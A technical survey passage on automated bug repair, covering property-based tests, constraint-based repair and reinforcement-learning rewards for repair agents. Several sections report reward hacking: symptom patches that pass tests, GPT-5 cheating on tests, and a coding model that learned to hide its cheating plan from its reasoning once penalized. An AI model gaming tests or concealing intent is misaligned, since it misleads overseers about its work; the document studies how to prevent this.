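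On the old code, a figure that starts at d DPI has d × r^k DPI after k rounds on a screen with ratio r, so the rule fails at every ratio except 1. Hypothesis would probably reduce the failure to a figure of 50 DPI, a ratio of 2 and one round. From this example, the agent can see that the bug requires a high-density screen but not a second save.

The table shows what happens to a 100 DPI figure at a ratio of 2. The display-only patch stops the screen code from multiplying a reloaded figure's DPI again. The loading patch replaces the stored DPI with the original.

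| Version | DPI after the first reload | DPI when shown again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old code | 200 | 400 | Fails |
| Display-only patch | 200 | 200 | Fails |
| Loading patch | 100 | 200 | Passes |
| Reference patch | 100 | 200 | Passes |

The display-only patch fails this property, as it would fail Matplotlib's own test, because the reloaded figure still has the wrong DPI. This also affects exported images, because Matplotlib uses the original DPI instead of the scaled one when it exports a figure at the figure's own resolution. Matplotlib treats 200 as the reloaded figure's original DPI, so the exported images would still come out at twice the intended resolution.

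The agent could write an invariant, a condition that must hold at a given point in every correct run, to reject the loading patch as well. For example, an assertion at the end of `__getstate__` could require the stored DPI to equal the original, and every existing test that saves a figure would then check this too. This requirement may be too strict. The wrong DPI in the file would matter if someone opened it in a version of Matplotlib without the patch, but Matplotlib already warns on loading that a figure saved in another version may not work correctly. A project that doesn't guarantee that such files will work might reasonably accept the loading patch.

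The diagnosis also points to a failure that the issue does not mention. Python's `copy.deepcopy` uses the same two routines as saving and loading, so if the save routine is at fault, a figure copied on a high-density screen should also come back with a doubled DPI. The test could choose at random between copying and saving, which would check both the diagnosis and the patch on this case too.

A related bug, matplotlib-25311, shows why a generator should vary more than numbers. Matplotlib could not save a figure with a draggable legend, and according to the issue report, draggable annotations caused the same error. *$V_1$* (2026), which studies how models choose among candidate patches, describes two repairs. One changed only the legend, while the other changed the parent class that legends and annotations share. A test that chose at random between a legend and an annotation would have rejected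 the legend-only patch.

### How many inputs a test needs

A property-based test can miss a fault if it draws too few inputs. Let q be the share of generated inputs that expose the fault, and n the number of inputs. If the draws are independent, each one misses with probability 1 − q, and all of them miss with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of detecting the fault is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n

Hypothesis draws 100 inputs by default, but developers can set a different number.

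| Share of inputs that expose the fault | Chance with 100 inputs | Chance with 500 inputs | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 3 |
| 10% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | 99% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,461 | 7% | 29% | 4,376 |

If the DPI test drew its four ratios equally often, 75 percent of its inputs would expose the old fault. The last row describes the date bug with a generator that picks random days from 2001 to 2040. Only one in 1,461 of those days is 29 February, so at the default setting this test would probably miss the fault.

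The agent can fix this by using the diagnosis to choose which inputs to favour. If half the generated dates are 29 February, ten inputs give a 99.9 percent chance of detection. The other half should still come from the whole calendar, because the diagnosis may be incomplete and the patch may break other dates.

A test that often fails on the old code can still miss a partial repair. A patch that corrects the DPI only at a ratio of 2 would still fail on half the inputs, but a patch that leaves one rare case unfixed could easily pass. The formula is also only a guide for Hypothesis, which doesn't draw its inputs uniformly or independently.

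### Properties written by language models

Naziri and colleagues tested two tools that use language models to write property-based tests. Proptest-AI gives a model the documentation of a function and asks it for up to five properties, then for tests of them. Proptest-AI doesn't run the tests. Agentic-PBT uses a coding agent that also reads the code and its callers, writes tests, runs them and investigates each failure. Its instructions allow only properties that are explicitly claimed in the code. If the agent decides that a failure is a false alarm, it revises the test.

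Each tool's developers evaluated it on Python libraries. In Proptest-AI's best configuration, which used GPT-4, 41.74 percent of the tests ran without error and passed. Agentic-PBT, running Claude Opus 4.1, reported 984 likely bugs in 933 Python modules. Its developers checked 50 of the reports that a model ranked in the top 80 percent, and judged 28 to be real bugs.

Naziri and colleagues ran both tools on ten large programs, including PyTorch, the PostgreSQL database and the Clang compiler. They sampled 30 documented features from each program and ran the resulting tests repeatedly for 30 minutes per program. The table gives the results with Claude Opus 5.

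| | Agentic-PBT | Proptest-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Valid tests | 2,352 | 6,853 |
| Distinct failures | 627 | 1,298 |
| Real faults among 30 sampled failures | 9 (30%) | 4 (13%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 16.7–47.9% | 5.3–29.7% |
| Model cost | $671 | $646 |

Most sampled failures were therefore false alarms, even those from the tool that had run and revised its own tests. The samples are too small to show that Agentic-PBT is more accurate.

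These rates cover only properties that failed, so they don't show what share of all the properties were wrong. Sound properties tested on correct code are left out, as are trivial ones that almost any program would satisfy. The programs are also mature, so there are few real faults to find. When an agent is repairing a reported bug, the code already has a known fault, and a larger share of the test failures may be real. But an agent that treated every failure in this study as a fault in the code would have tried to repair correct code more than half the time.

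The researchers filed 180 bug reports from Agentic-PBT's tests, including 44 for bugs that others had also reported after the model's training data ended. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the other 136 and rejected three. One test found a fault in cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule. Cronie's manual describes a notation that should run a job every second day from Sunday, which excludes Monday. The agent wrote a 92-line model of the scheduling rules and compared its times with cronie's, which also included a run at midnight on Monday.

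For 78 percent of the tests, the rule came from the documentation. This is useful for repair because documentation can supply a correct value that the agent could not infer from faulty code. But some documented rules are hard to test because the program doesn't show the behaviour they describe. The DPI rule avoids this problem because a test can read the number directly from the figure.

A symptom patch could also exploit a gap in some of the generated tests. The PostgreSQL test discards any query that the server rejects, because the generator may have produced an invalid one. It therefore can't detect a server that wrongly rejects a valid query. If a test of the date reader discarded rejected dates in the same way, an agent could pass it by making the date reader reject 29 February. The test should instead determine which dates are valid before it calls the program.

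Models can also produce suitable rules for patches. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) includes a checklist for judging patches for matplotlib-25332, another bug in saving figures. One item requires a figure's labels to stay aligned after saving and reloading. A property-based test could check this with different numbers of charts and labels. Other items only check which files the patch changes, which doesn't show whether the patch works.

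EviRepair's lists of inputs to block and behaviours to keep could also guide a generator. But a brief search found no study that turned an agent's own diagnosis into properties and measured whether the agent then repaired more bugs or produced fewer patches that fixed only the symptom. The closest results come from ordinary generated tests, which helped agents only when the tests were valid and strict enough.

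### Building the patch from a condition

Constraint-based repair is stricter than a property-based test. It derives a condition that the program must satisfy and constructs a patch to enforce it, whereas a property-based test samples inputs after the edit. Gao and colleagues introduced an influential example, ExtractFix, in 2021. *Program Repair* (2022), an overview of the field, describes how it works.

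ExtractFix starts with an input that crashes the program and uses a sanitizer to identify the memory error or other violation behind the crash. It then uses a template for that type of crash to write a crash-free constraint, a condition that rules out the crash at the line where it occurs. The templates cover seven types of crash, including failed assertions, buffer overflows and integer overflows.

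The place to edit is often earlier in the program, so ExtractFix carries the condition back to it. Let C be the condition at the crash and S the code between the edit and the crash. ExtractFix looks for a condition C′ such that

if C′ holds before S runs, then C holds after S runs

Suppose an array has ten slots, numbered 0 to 9. The program calculates j = 2i + 1 and then writes to slot j. The crash-free constraint is 0 ≤ j ≤ 9. Replacing j with 2i + 1 gives 0 ≤ 2i + 1 ≤ 9, so i, a whole number, must be between 0 and 4 before the calculation. ExtractFix would then construct a patch that guarantees i is in this range. To carry conditions through more complicated code, it uses symbolic execution, which follows the program with symbols in place of actual values.

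If the analysis is correct, no input can trigger that crash in the patched program. A property-based test can't guarantee this, however many inputs it draws. But the condition only rules out the crash. In the array example, a patch could satisfy it by rejecting any i above 4, even if the root cause is an earlier mistake that made i too large. In the date bug, the condition is that the date isn't empty, and a patch that skips empty dates satisfies it. The DPI bug doesn't cause a crash, so ExtractFix would have no condition to start from.

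ExtractFix also depends on a single test that triggers the bug. In a first manual evaluation, Nazir and Pinzger (2022, *Presentation*) found that this dependence limits what ExtractFix can do. Their version, SymDefFix, uses symbolic execution instead of that test to detect the error and find places to edit.

*Agent That Debugs* (2025) describes VulDebugger, a more recent system that passes the condition to a language model. VulDebugger simplifies ExtractFix's constraints and uses a template to put them into plain language. Each time the model chooses a line to inspect, VulDebugger prompts it to work out what the program's state should be there to avoid the crash. The paper's reason for this change is that carrying a constraint through the code doesn't always work. The model's estimate can cover more programs, but it is no longer a proof.

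A person can also supply the condition. According to *Program Repair by Fuzzing over Patch and Input Space* (2023), Senx generates patches from safety properties that people specify. The paper also mentions Fix2Fit, which discards bad patches using extra test inputs generated by fuzzing, or running a program on many automatically varied inputs. Agents that test their patches on generated inputs extend an approach that predates language models.

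### Rules inferred from a program's runs

When nobody has written down a rule, a tool can try to infer one. Daikon, which Michael Ernst and colleagues began developing in the late 1990s, records a program's values while its tests run. It reports conditions that held at a given point in every run, such as "this number is never negative". These are called likely invariants, because another run might break them.

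The DPI bug shows why it is risky to infer rules only from runs that seem to work. On an ordinary screen, a figure's current DPI, its original DPI and the DPI in the saved file are all the same, so Daikon could infer two rules about saving.

| Inferred rule | Ordinary screen | Old code, ratio of 2 | Reference patch, ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stored DPI equals the current DPI | Holds | Holds (200 and 200) | Fails (100 and 200) |
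| The stored DPI equals the original DPI | Holds | Fails (200 and 100) | Holds (100 and 100) |

The rule about the current DPI describes the bug itself, so enforcing it would reject the correct patch. An agent needs a failing run to tell which rule to keep. It could infer rules from passing runs and keep those that the failing run breaks, although the failing run may break some of them by coincidence. Smytzek and colleagues' FORECAST similarly looks for differences between passing and failing runs.

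Several repair systems also derive conditions from program runs. *SoK* (2025), a survey of vulnerability repair, reports that VulnFix infers its constraints from examples. *ContraFix* (2026) compares runs that reproduce a vulnerability with similar runs that behave correctly. It turns the differences into a repair specification, which records where safe behaviour ends and how much code the patch should cover. A language model then uses the specification to write the patch. This is close to deriving a rule from a diagnosis, though the specification comes from recorded runs rather than an agent's own explanation.

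### When the diagnosis behind the rule is wrong

If an agent derives a property from a wrong diagnosis, the test applies the mistake to every input it generates. The agent may then reject a correct patch or change working code. Tan and colleagues found that misaligned tests lowered the share of issues resolved. A misaligned property could do more harm than a single misaligned test because it covers more cases.

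One safeguard is to run the test on more than one version of the program. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* checks each generated test against both the buggy program and the developers' fix, so a test must do more than agree with the model's own patch. When there is no developers' fix, an agent can still require the test to fail on the buggy program and to agree with behaviour that the project documents or already tests.

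The table applies these two checks to rules from three different diagnoses of the DPI bug.

| What the agent blames | Rule | On the old code | Documented behaviour | Patch that satisfies the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The screen scaling | Showing a figure never changes its DPI | Fails | Contradicts it | Removes the scaling |
| The scaling of reloaded figures | A reloaded figure appears on screen at its original DPI times the ratio | Fails | Agrees | May correct only the display |
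| The save routine | A reloaded figure has its original DPI before any screen shows it | Fails | Agrees | Corrects saving or loading |

All three rules fail on the old code, so checking for that failure can't by itself identify the right diagnosis. Matplotlib's documentation describes the scaling as intended, so the first rule is wrong. Testing that rule only on ordinary screens would not have exposed the problem, because the scale factor there is 1. The agent has to look at unsaved figures on high-density screens, and if it already blames the scaling, it may dismiss them as further examples of the bug.

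The rule about the reloaded figure's appearance holds for the repaired program and passes both checks, but it still accepts a display-only patch because it checks the value too late. Mutants of a display-only patch might not reveal this problem either.

An agent can reduce this risk by writing the rule for the earliest value it can observe. If the reloaded figure already has 200 DPI before the display code runs, the agent should move the check from the screen to the reloaded figure, and then to the value that the save routine stores. At each point it should ask whether the value is already wrong. The framework should let the agent move the check only before it writes its patch.

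## Training rewards for repairing the cause

Training changes the model, whereas prompts, pipelines and tests act on one repair at a time. What the model learns depends on the reward, the score each attempt receives during training.

### Learning from test results

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For bug repair, the simplest score is 1 if the patch passes a set of tests and 0 if it doesn't. This is an outcome reward, because it depends only on the finished patch. A process reward scores steps along the way, such as finding the right file or reproducing the bug.

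One common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each issue several times and compares the attempts with one another:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat what it wrote in the others.

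Suppose a model tries to fix the date bug six times. The table compares training on a test that only checks for a crash with training on tests that also check the exported file.

| Attempts | Reward, crash test | Advantage | Reward, crash and export tests | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two repair the date reader | 1 | +0.71 | 1 | +1.41 |
| Two make the page skip empty dates | 1 | +0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
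| Two leave the crash in place | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.71 |

With the crash test alone, a symptom patch gets the same score as a repair, so training reinforces it just as much. More attempts would not change that. Skipping empty dates may take only one line, so the model might try it more often than the real repair, and training would then mostly reinforce the symptom patch.

The same reward can encourage cheating if the model can read the tests. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 often passed tests that it could pass only by cheating. An agent that did this during training would receive the full reward.

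Even so, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends test results as the main reward for program repair whenever patches can be tested. It suggests adding other signals only to make the feedback more detailed or the training more stable.

### A reward with four terms

Mohsin and colleagues trained the model from their prompt experiments, Qwen3-Coder-30B, to write both a patch and a test for it. The reward for each attempt has four terms:

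reward = 3.0 × correctness + 1.0 × verification + 0.4 × edit placement + 0.2 × process

Correctness is 1 if the patch passes the benchmark's hidden tests and 0 otherwise.

Verification scores the agent's own test on a set of wrong versions of the program. The set contains mutants of the agent's patch and any failed patches from the other five attempts at the same issue. It leaves out mutants that pass the hidden tests. The term is calculated as follows:

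verification = share of wrong versions rejected + 0.5 if the test rejects them all − penalty

The penalty is 0.5 if the test accepts an incorrect patch from the agent, 0.25 if it rejects a correct one, and 0 otherwise.

The edit placement term, from 0 to 1, rewards an edit that is in a plausible location and differs from the group's other edits. The process term, also from 0 to 1, rewards the agent for reproducing the failure before editing the code. Both terms count only if the patch is correct or the verification term is above zero.

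The table shows the scores for two attempts, each with eight mutants as its wrong versions. The first attempt scores zero on the last two terms, and the second scores the maximum on both.

| Term | Correct patch, test rejects six of eight mutants | Wrong patch, test rejects all eight mutants and the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3.0 | 0 |
| Verification | 6/8 = 0.75 | 8/8 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Edit placement | 0 | 0.4 |
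| Process | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 3.75 | 2.1 |

Every correct patch scores higher than every wrong one. A wrong patch scores at most 2.1, while a correct patch scores at least 2.75, even if its test catches no wrong versions and also rejects the patch itself.

If the hidden tests reject a symptom patch, it earns nothing for correctness. It also becomes one of the wrong versions that the other attempts' tests should reject, so the model is rewarded for writing tests that distinguish symptom patches from repairs. If the hidden tests accept the patch, it earns the full 3.0 and the other attempts' tests get no credit for rejecting it.

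Neither of the two small reward terms depends on the agent's diagnosis. An agent could blame the display code, edit the save routine and still receive the full reward for edit placement. The process term also had little room to improve the model's behavior on SWE-bench Verified, where the model already reproduced the failure first in 92.1 percent of its trajectories before this training.

One weakness of the formula is that it can score a useless test above an honest one. A test that runs the patched code and then always fails would reject all eight mutants, but also a correct patch. Its verification score would be 1 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 1.25, while the honest test in the table scores 0.75. Mohsin and colleagues added the penalty to discourage such tests, but it is smaller than the bonus for rejecting every mutant. After training, the model's tests accepted 80 percent of correct patches, up from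 72, so the model does not seem to have exploited this weakness.

The other weakness appears when all six attempts at an issue fail. The attempt with the best test can still get a positive advantage, and training then reinforces its wrong patch along with its test.

### What the training achieved

Before reinforcement learning, Mohsin and colleagues trained the model to imitate 5,061 recorded trajectories from 230 issues. They gave more weight to trajectories with well-supported patches, and extra weight to those that explored new locations or took fewer steps. The table shows the results on the other 270 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Each row from the third onward adds something to the reinforcement learning reward.

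| Training | pass@1 | Verifier precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Imitation only | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Imitation, then reward for correctness alone | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| With the verification reward | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| With credit for individual assertions (full reward) | 43.0% | 41.7% |

Reinforcement learning with the full reward added 7.8 points, 4.4 of them from the correctness reward alone. The verification reward added another 1.1 points, or only three of the 270 issues, but it greatly improved the tests.

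The reward for individual assertions divides one unit of credit per mutant equally among the assertions that detect that mutant. Suppose three mutants of the repaired date reader return nothing, 28 February and 1 March respectively. An assertion that the result isn't empty detects only the first, while an assertion that the result is 29 February detects all three. The two assertions split the credit for the first mutant, so the first assertion gets 0.5 and the second gets 2.5. Training therefore favours assertions that check exact values. When Mohsin and colleagues shuffled the credit among the assertions, pass@1 fell to 40.0 percent and precision to 31.5 percent.

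Removing the mutants from training had a larger effect than removing any other component. It lowered pass@1 to 38.1 percent, below the result with the reward for correctness alone. The tests also became more substantial, with a median of no assertions before reinforcement learning and 11 afterwards.

Verifier precision is the share of accepted patches that are correct, so even after training, most of the patches the tests accepted were wrong. This is partly because only about one patch in ten was correct. That estimate follows from the precision and the trained tests' acceptance rates, which were 80 percent for correct patches and 12.6 percent for wrong ones. The tests were more useful for choosing among the agent's own patches. At least one of eight attempts was correct on 60.7 percent of the issues, and the agent picked a correct one on 50.5 percent.

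After reinforcement learning, the tests rejected 91 percent of familiar mutants, up from 80 percent, and 74 percent of other systems' wrong patches, up from 62 percent. The improvement therefore carried over to real mistakes.

Mohsin and colleagues also combined the original and trained models to see where the gain came from. The original model resolved 31.9 percent of the issues when it wrote both the patches and the tests. That rose to 38.5 percent when the trained model wrote only the patches, and to 36.5 percent when it wrote only the tests. Much of the improvement therefore came from better tests.

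In all these figures, a correct patch is one that passes the benchmark's tests. They don't show how many of the additional patches repaired the cause, or whether the trained agent followed its own diagnosis more often.

### Rewards for finding the right place

Passing tests is a sparse reward. An agent may take a hundred steps and then receive a single number that doesn't show which of them helped. Several systems therefore reward individual parts of the work.

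Ma, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SoRFT*, divided repair into the same kind of stages as Agentless: finding the file, the function and the lines, then writing the edit. They scored each stage by its overlap with the developers' patch, without running any tests. The score combines precision, the share of the model's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that it found:

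reward = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

This formula weights recall heavily, as the file stage shows.

| What the model names | Precision | Recall | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one file that the developers changed | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| That file and one other | 0.5 | 1 | 0.91 |
| That file and four others | 0.2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| One of two files that the developers changed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
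| Only wrong files | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the DPI bug, a model would still receive a reward of 0.71 if it named `figure.py` along with the four display files that the best agent edited. The reward therefore trains the model to include the right location but only weakly discourages it from adding wrong ones.

SoRFT also can't teach a model to follow its own findings. In training, each stage starts from the correct answer to the previous one, so the model writes its edit in the right code even if it would have chosen the wrong function. Training therefore never penalizes it for naming one place and editing another. The edit reward could also give a high score to an edit that matches the developers' lines except for one wrong value, and a low score to a correct repair that is written differently.

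Using the Agentless framework, SoRFT's 7-billion-parameter model resolved 21.4 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, and its 32-billion-parameter model resolved 30.8 percent. Both resolved more issues than the other trained open models of similar size in the comparison, but those models used different frameworks, so the reward may not explain the difference.

Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, had more information about each fault because they inserted the bugs themselves, in 77 projects. To build training examples, they had a strong model propose several possible next steps at each point in a repair, and a program chose the best one. Its score for a step goes up if the step

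- improves the test results
- moves closer to the code that the tests exercise
- edits the code in the direction of the hidden repair
- reveals useful debugging information

Long or repetitive steps lower the score. In the later reinforcement stage, a separate agent scores intermediate steps against a rubric (a checklist of criteria).

The third item in the list could distinguish a repair from a symptom patch even when the tests can't, because making the page skip empty dates brings the code no closer to a repaired date reader. The second item is weaker because the tests also exercise the page. None of the items compares the edit with the agent's explanation, so an agent that made the right edit despite a wrong diagnosis would lose no reward.

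### Rewards for parts of a patch

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *BOOSTAPR* that a reward should distinguish the lines of a patch that address the root cause from incidental changes. They first train their system, BoostAPR, to imitate examples in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet explains the cause of a bug and then fixes it. They kept only the examples whose patches passed all the tests, about 35 percent.

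Reinforcement learning then uses two reward models. The first predicts the quality of a whole patch. Its training scores depended on whether a patch could be applied and what share of the tests it passed, with a deduction for changing many lines. The second divides the predicted score among the groups of changed lines. For example, if it rates one group 1 and another 0, the group rated 1 gets 88 percent of the reward and the other gets 12 percent.

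The labels for training the second model do not identify the root cause. In a patch that passes, every changed line counts as good, including a line that skips empty dates. In a patch that fails, the changed lines that appear in the stack trace count as bad where possible. On the date bug, this could mark the wrong edit as bad, because the date reader isn't in the trace and a bad edit there would count as neutral. The deduction for large edits may also favour a one-line patch for the symptom over a longer repair of the cause.

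BoostAPR resolved 40.7 percent of SWE-bench Verified, 22.9 percentage points more than the same model before training. Most of the gain came from the first reward model, and the second mainly helped with unfamiliar bugs and made training more efficient. No part of the reward checks the patch against a stated cause. The model isn't allowed to write an explanation during reinforcement learning, so that the reward reflects only the patch.

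### Rewards for writing and passing tests

Tao and colleagues trained ExecCritic's two agents with graded rewards. The repair agent works toward one of the developers' fail-to-pass tests.

| The repair agent's final patch | Reward |
|---|---|
| Missing or invalid | 0 |
| Fails the selected test | 0.1 |
| Passes the selected test but fails the full hidden suite | 0.2 |
| Passes both after revision | 1.0 |
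| Passes both on the first attempt | 1.5 |

The large jump in reward from 0.2 to 1.0 discourages patches that pass one test but leave the rest of the bug in place. But a symptom patch gets the lower reward only if it fails another hidden test.

The extra 0.5 for a correct first attempt is meant to stop the agent from submitting a rough patch and waiting for feedback. With it, the share of SWE-bench Verified issues the agent resolved rose from 66.4 to 68.3 percent on the first attempt and from 71.4 to 72.6 percent after revision.

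The test agent gets no positive reward unless its test fails on the old code and passes on the developers' fix. If the test does both, the agent gets 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0, depending on how well the test sorts up to eight other patches into correct and wrong ones. The sorting score is the average of the share of correct patches the test accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects. For example, a test that accepts both correct patches and rejects three of six wrong ones scores (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, which earns the agent 0.2. If it rejects four of the six, it scores 0.83 and earns 0.5. Only a perfect score earns 1.0. If the wrong patches include symptom patches, this reward directly trains the agent to write tests that catch them.

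The quality of the tests also affects what the repair agent learns. When Tao and colleagues trained it on generated tests, its final result was 70.9 percent, compared with 72.6 percent with the developers' tests. A wrong test can give a correct patch a reward of only 0.1, so training may teach the agent to avoid good repairs. Neither agent's reward depends on a stated cause. The test agent submits a description of the expected behaviour, but its reward comes from running the test.

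Repair-R1, a 2025 system, has the model write tests before the repair. According to Masud and colleagues, it uses rule-based rewards for the tests, the repair and the output format. Writing a good test first could keep the model focused on the failure, but none of the three rewards depends on whether the repair acts on a diagnosis.

*An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards a tester for breaking the repaired program. Its system, FixAudit, solves short programming contest problems. In one example, a program must find how far each lantern's light has to reach for the lanterns to cover a street. The program checks the gaps between lanterns and the right end of the street, but not the left end. With lanterns at positions 8 and 9 on a street of length 10, it outputs 1 instead of 8.

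The tester reads the program and looks for an input like this one. It gets a reward only if its expected answer matches a reference solution's and at least one repaired program gets the answer wrong. The repairer gets no reward if it breaks a test that passed before. In its second round of training, it receives the tester's input as a hint, but only hidden tests determine its reward, so adding a special case for that input doesn't help it.

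This is a promising way to expose symptom patches, because the tester can read the patch and write tests for what it leaves broken. But this is easier in a contest problem, where the tester can supply any input and see the whole result, and a reference solution gives the right answer. In a large project, the tester might have to find another feature that uses the faulty code, such as the exporter in the date example, and the developers' fix would have to supply the correct result.

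### Rewards from a rubric

A rubric can include requirements that no test covers, such as repairing a function instead of its caller. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, an agent explores the project and writes criteria for judging patches, each with a weight from 1 to 3. A language model then marks each criterion as met or not, and the patch's score is the weighted share of criteria met. The criteria cover the scope of the edit, the requirements in the issue, cheating and poor practice, and behaviour when the program runs.

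The researchers used these scores to choose among finished patches and left training with them to future work. With 16 patches per issue from Qwen3-Coder-30B, choosing by rubric score resolved 54.2 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 39.6 percent for choosing at random. A perfect choice would have resolved 65.6 percent.

Rubrics can also catch some symptom patches that pass the tests. The researchers had GPT-5 examine cases from 100 issues in which a patch passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on its rubric. GPT-5 judged 54 percent of the failed criteria useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. It judged the other 46 percent unhelpful, for example because they were redundant or demanded one particular fix. The exact split is uncertain because it relies on a model's judgment.

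If the training reward is the weighted rubric score, a patch that misses the root cause would lose little reward. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria with an average weight of 2, and one criterion of weight 3 requires the patch to correct the date reader. A patch that fails only this criterion gets 37 of 40 points, or 0.925. The original developers' patches averaged 0.82 on rubrics written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a patch that fixes only the symptom could easily outscore the original fix. Developers training the agent could avoid this by withholding the whole reward when a patch fails the root-cause criterion, but then a mistaken criterion would do more damage.

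The model that scores the patch receives the issue, the rubric and the patch, but not the agent's reasoning. It can therefore check the patch against the rubric writer's idea of the cause, but not against the agent's own diagnosis.

### Rewarding the diagnosis itself

If training rewards an agent when its patch agrees with its diagnosis, the agent could earn the reward by fitting the diagnosis to the patch. For example, an agent that makes a page skip empty dates could write that the page doesn't handle missing dates, without explaining why they are missing. If a language model scores the explanation, training will also favour explanations that the model scores highly, even if they are wrong.

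Some evidence supports this concern. The rubric system hides the agent's reasoning from the scoring model because earlier work had shown that such reasoning can unduly influence a verifier. People can be influenced too, and some participants in Kang and colleagues' study accepted a wrong explanation with little scrutiny. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a related effect in 2025. When they penalized a coding model for writing in its reasoning that it planned to cheat on tests, it learned to leave out the plan and kept cheating. None of these cases involved training a repair agent on the quality of its diagnosis, so they show a risk but not its size.

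BoostAPR leaves explanations out of reinforcement learning, so the model can't gain reward by writing a persuasive diagnosis. This also means the reward can't depend on whether the patch matches a diagnosis.

Another approach is to reward the reasoning only when the code works. Masud and colleagues describe Posterior-GRPO, a code-generation method that does this. Suppose a patch gets 1 for passing the tests and up to 0.5 more for its explanation. A failed patch gets 0 however convincing its explanation. But if the tests don't catch a patch that fixes only the symptom, that patch could get 1.5 with a polished explanation, while a real repair with a clumsy one got 1.1.

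Inserted bugs are a stronger safeguard because the trainer knows the fault and doesn't need to judge how convincing the diagnosis is. The trainer could require the agent to name the faulty function and the wrong value before editing, and a program could compare the agent's answer with the inserted fault. Gogleva and colleagues scored diagnoses in a similar way for their simulated gene networks. An agent that blamed the page for the date bug would get no reward, however well it argued.

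The agent could still name the date reader correctly and then patch the page, so the patch would need its own check. A trainer who knows the fault can write a test that calls the date reader directly. That test would reject the symptom patch whether or not the agent wrote a diagnosis, so the diagnosis reward would mainly help by giving partial credit when the agent found the cause but failed to repair it. Training on inserted bugs may also transfer poorly to real ones, which can involve missing features or several faults at once.

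Developers could also reward an agent for a diagnosis that helps a second agent write a patch. The first agent would earn the reward if that patch passed tests that the second agent's unaided patch had failed. Skarich found that models given a wrong plan often write failing patches, so a persuasive but false diagnosis would probably earn little. But the first agent could still earn the reward by describing in detail a patch that fixes only the symptom, unless the tests fail such patches.

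Researchers could test whether any of these rewards strengthened the link between diagnosis and patch by replacing the agent's stated cause with a different one and comparing how often the edit follows the replacement before and after training. If the explanations scored higher after training but the edits followed the stated cause no more often, the model would only have learned to write better explanations.
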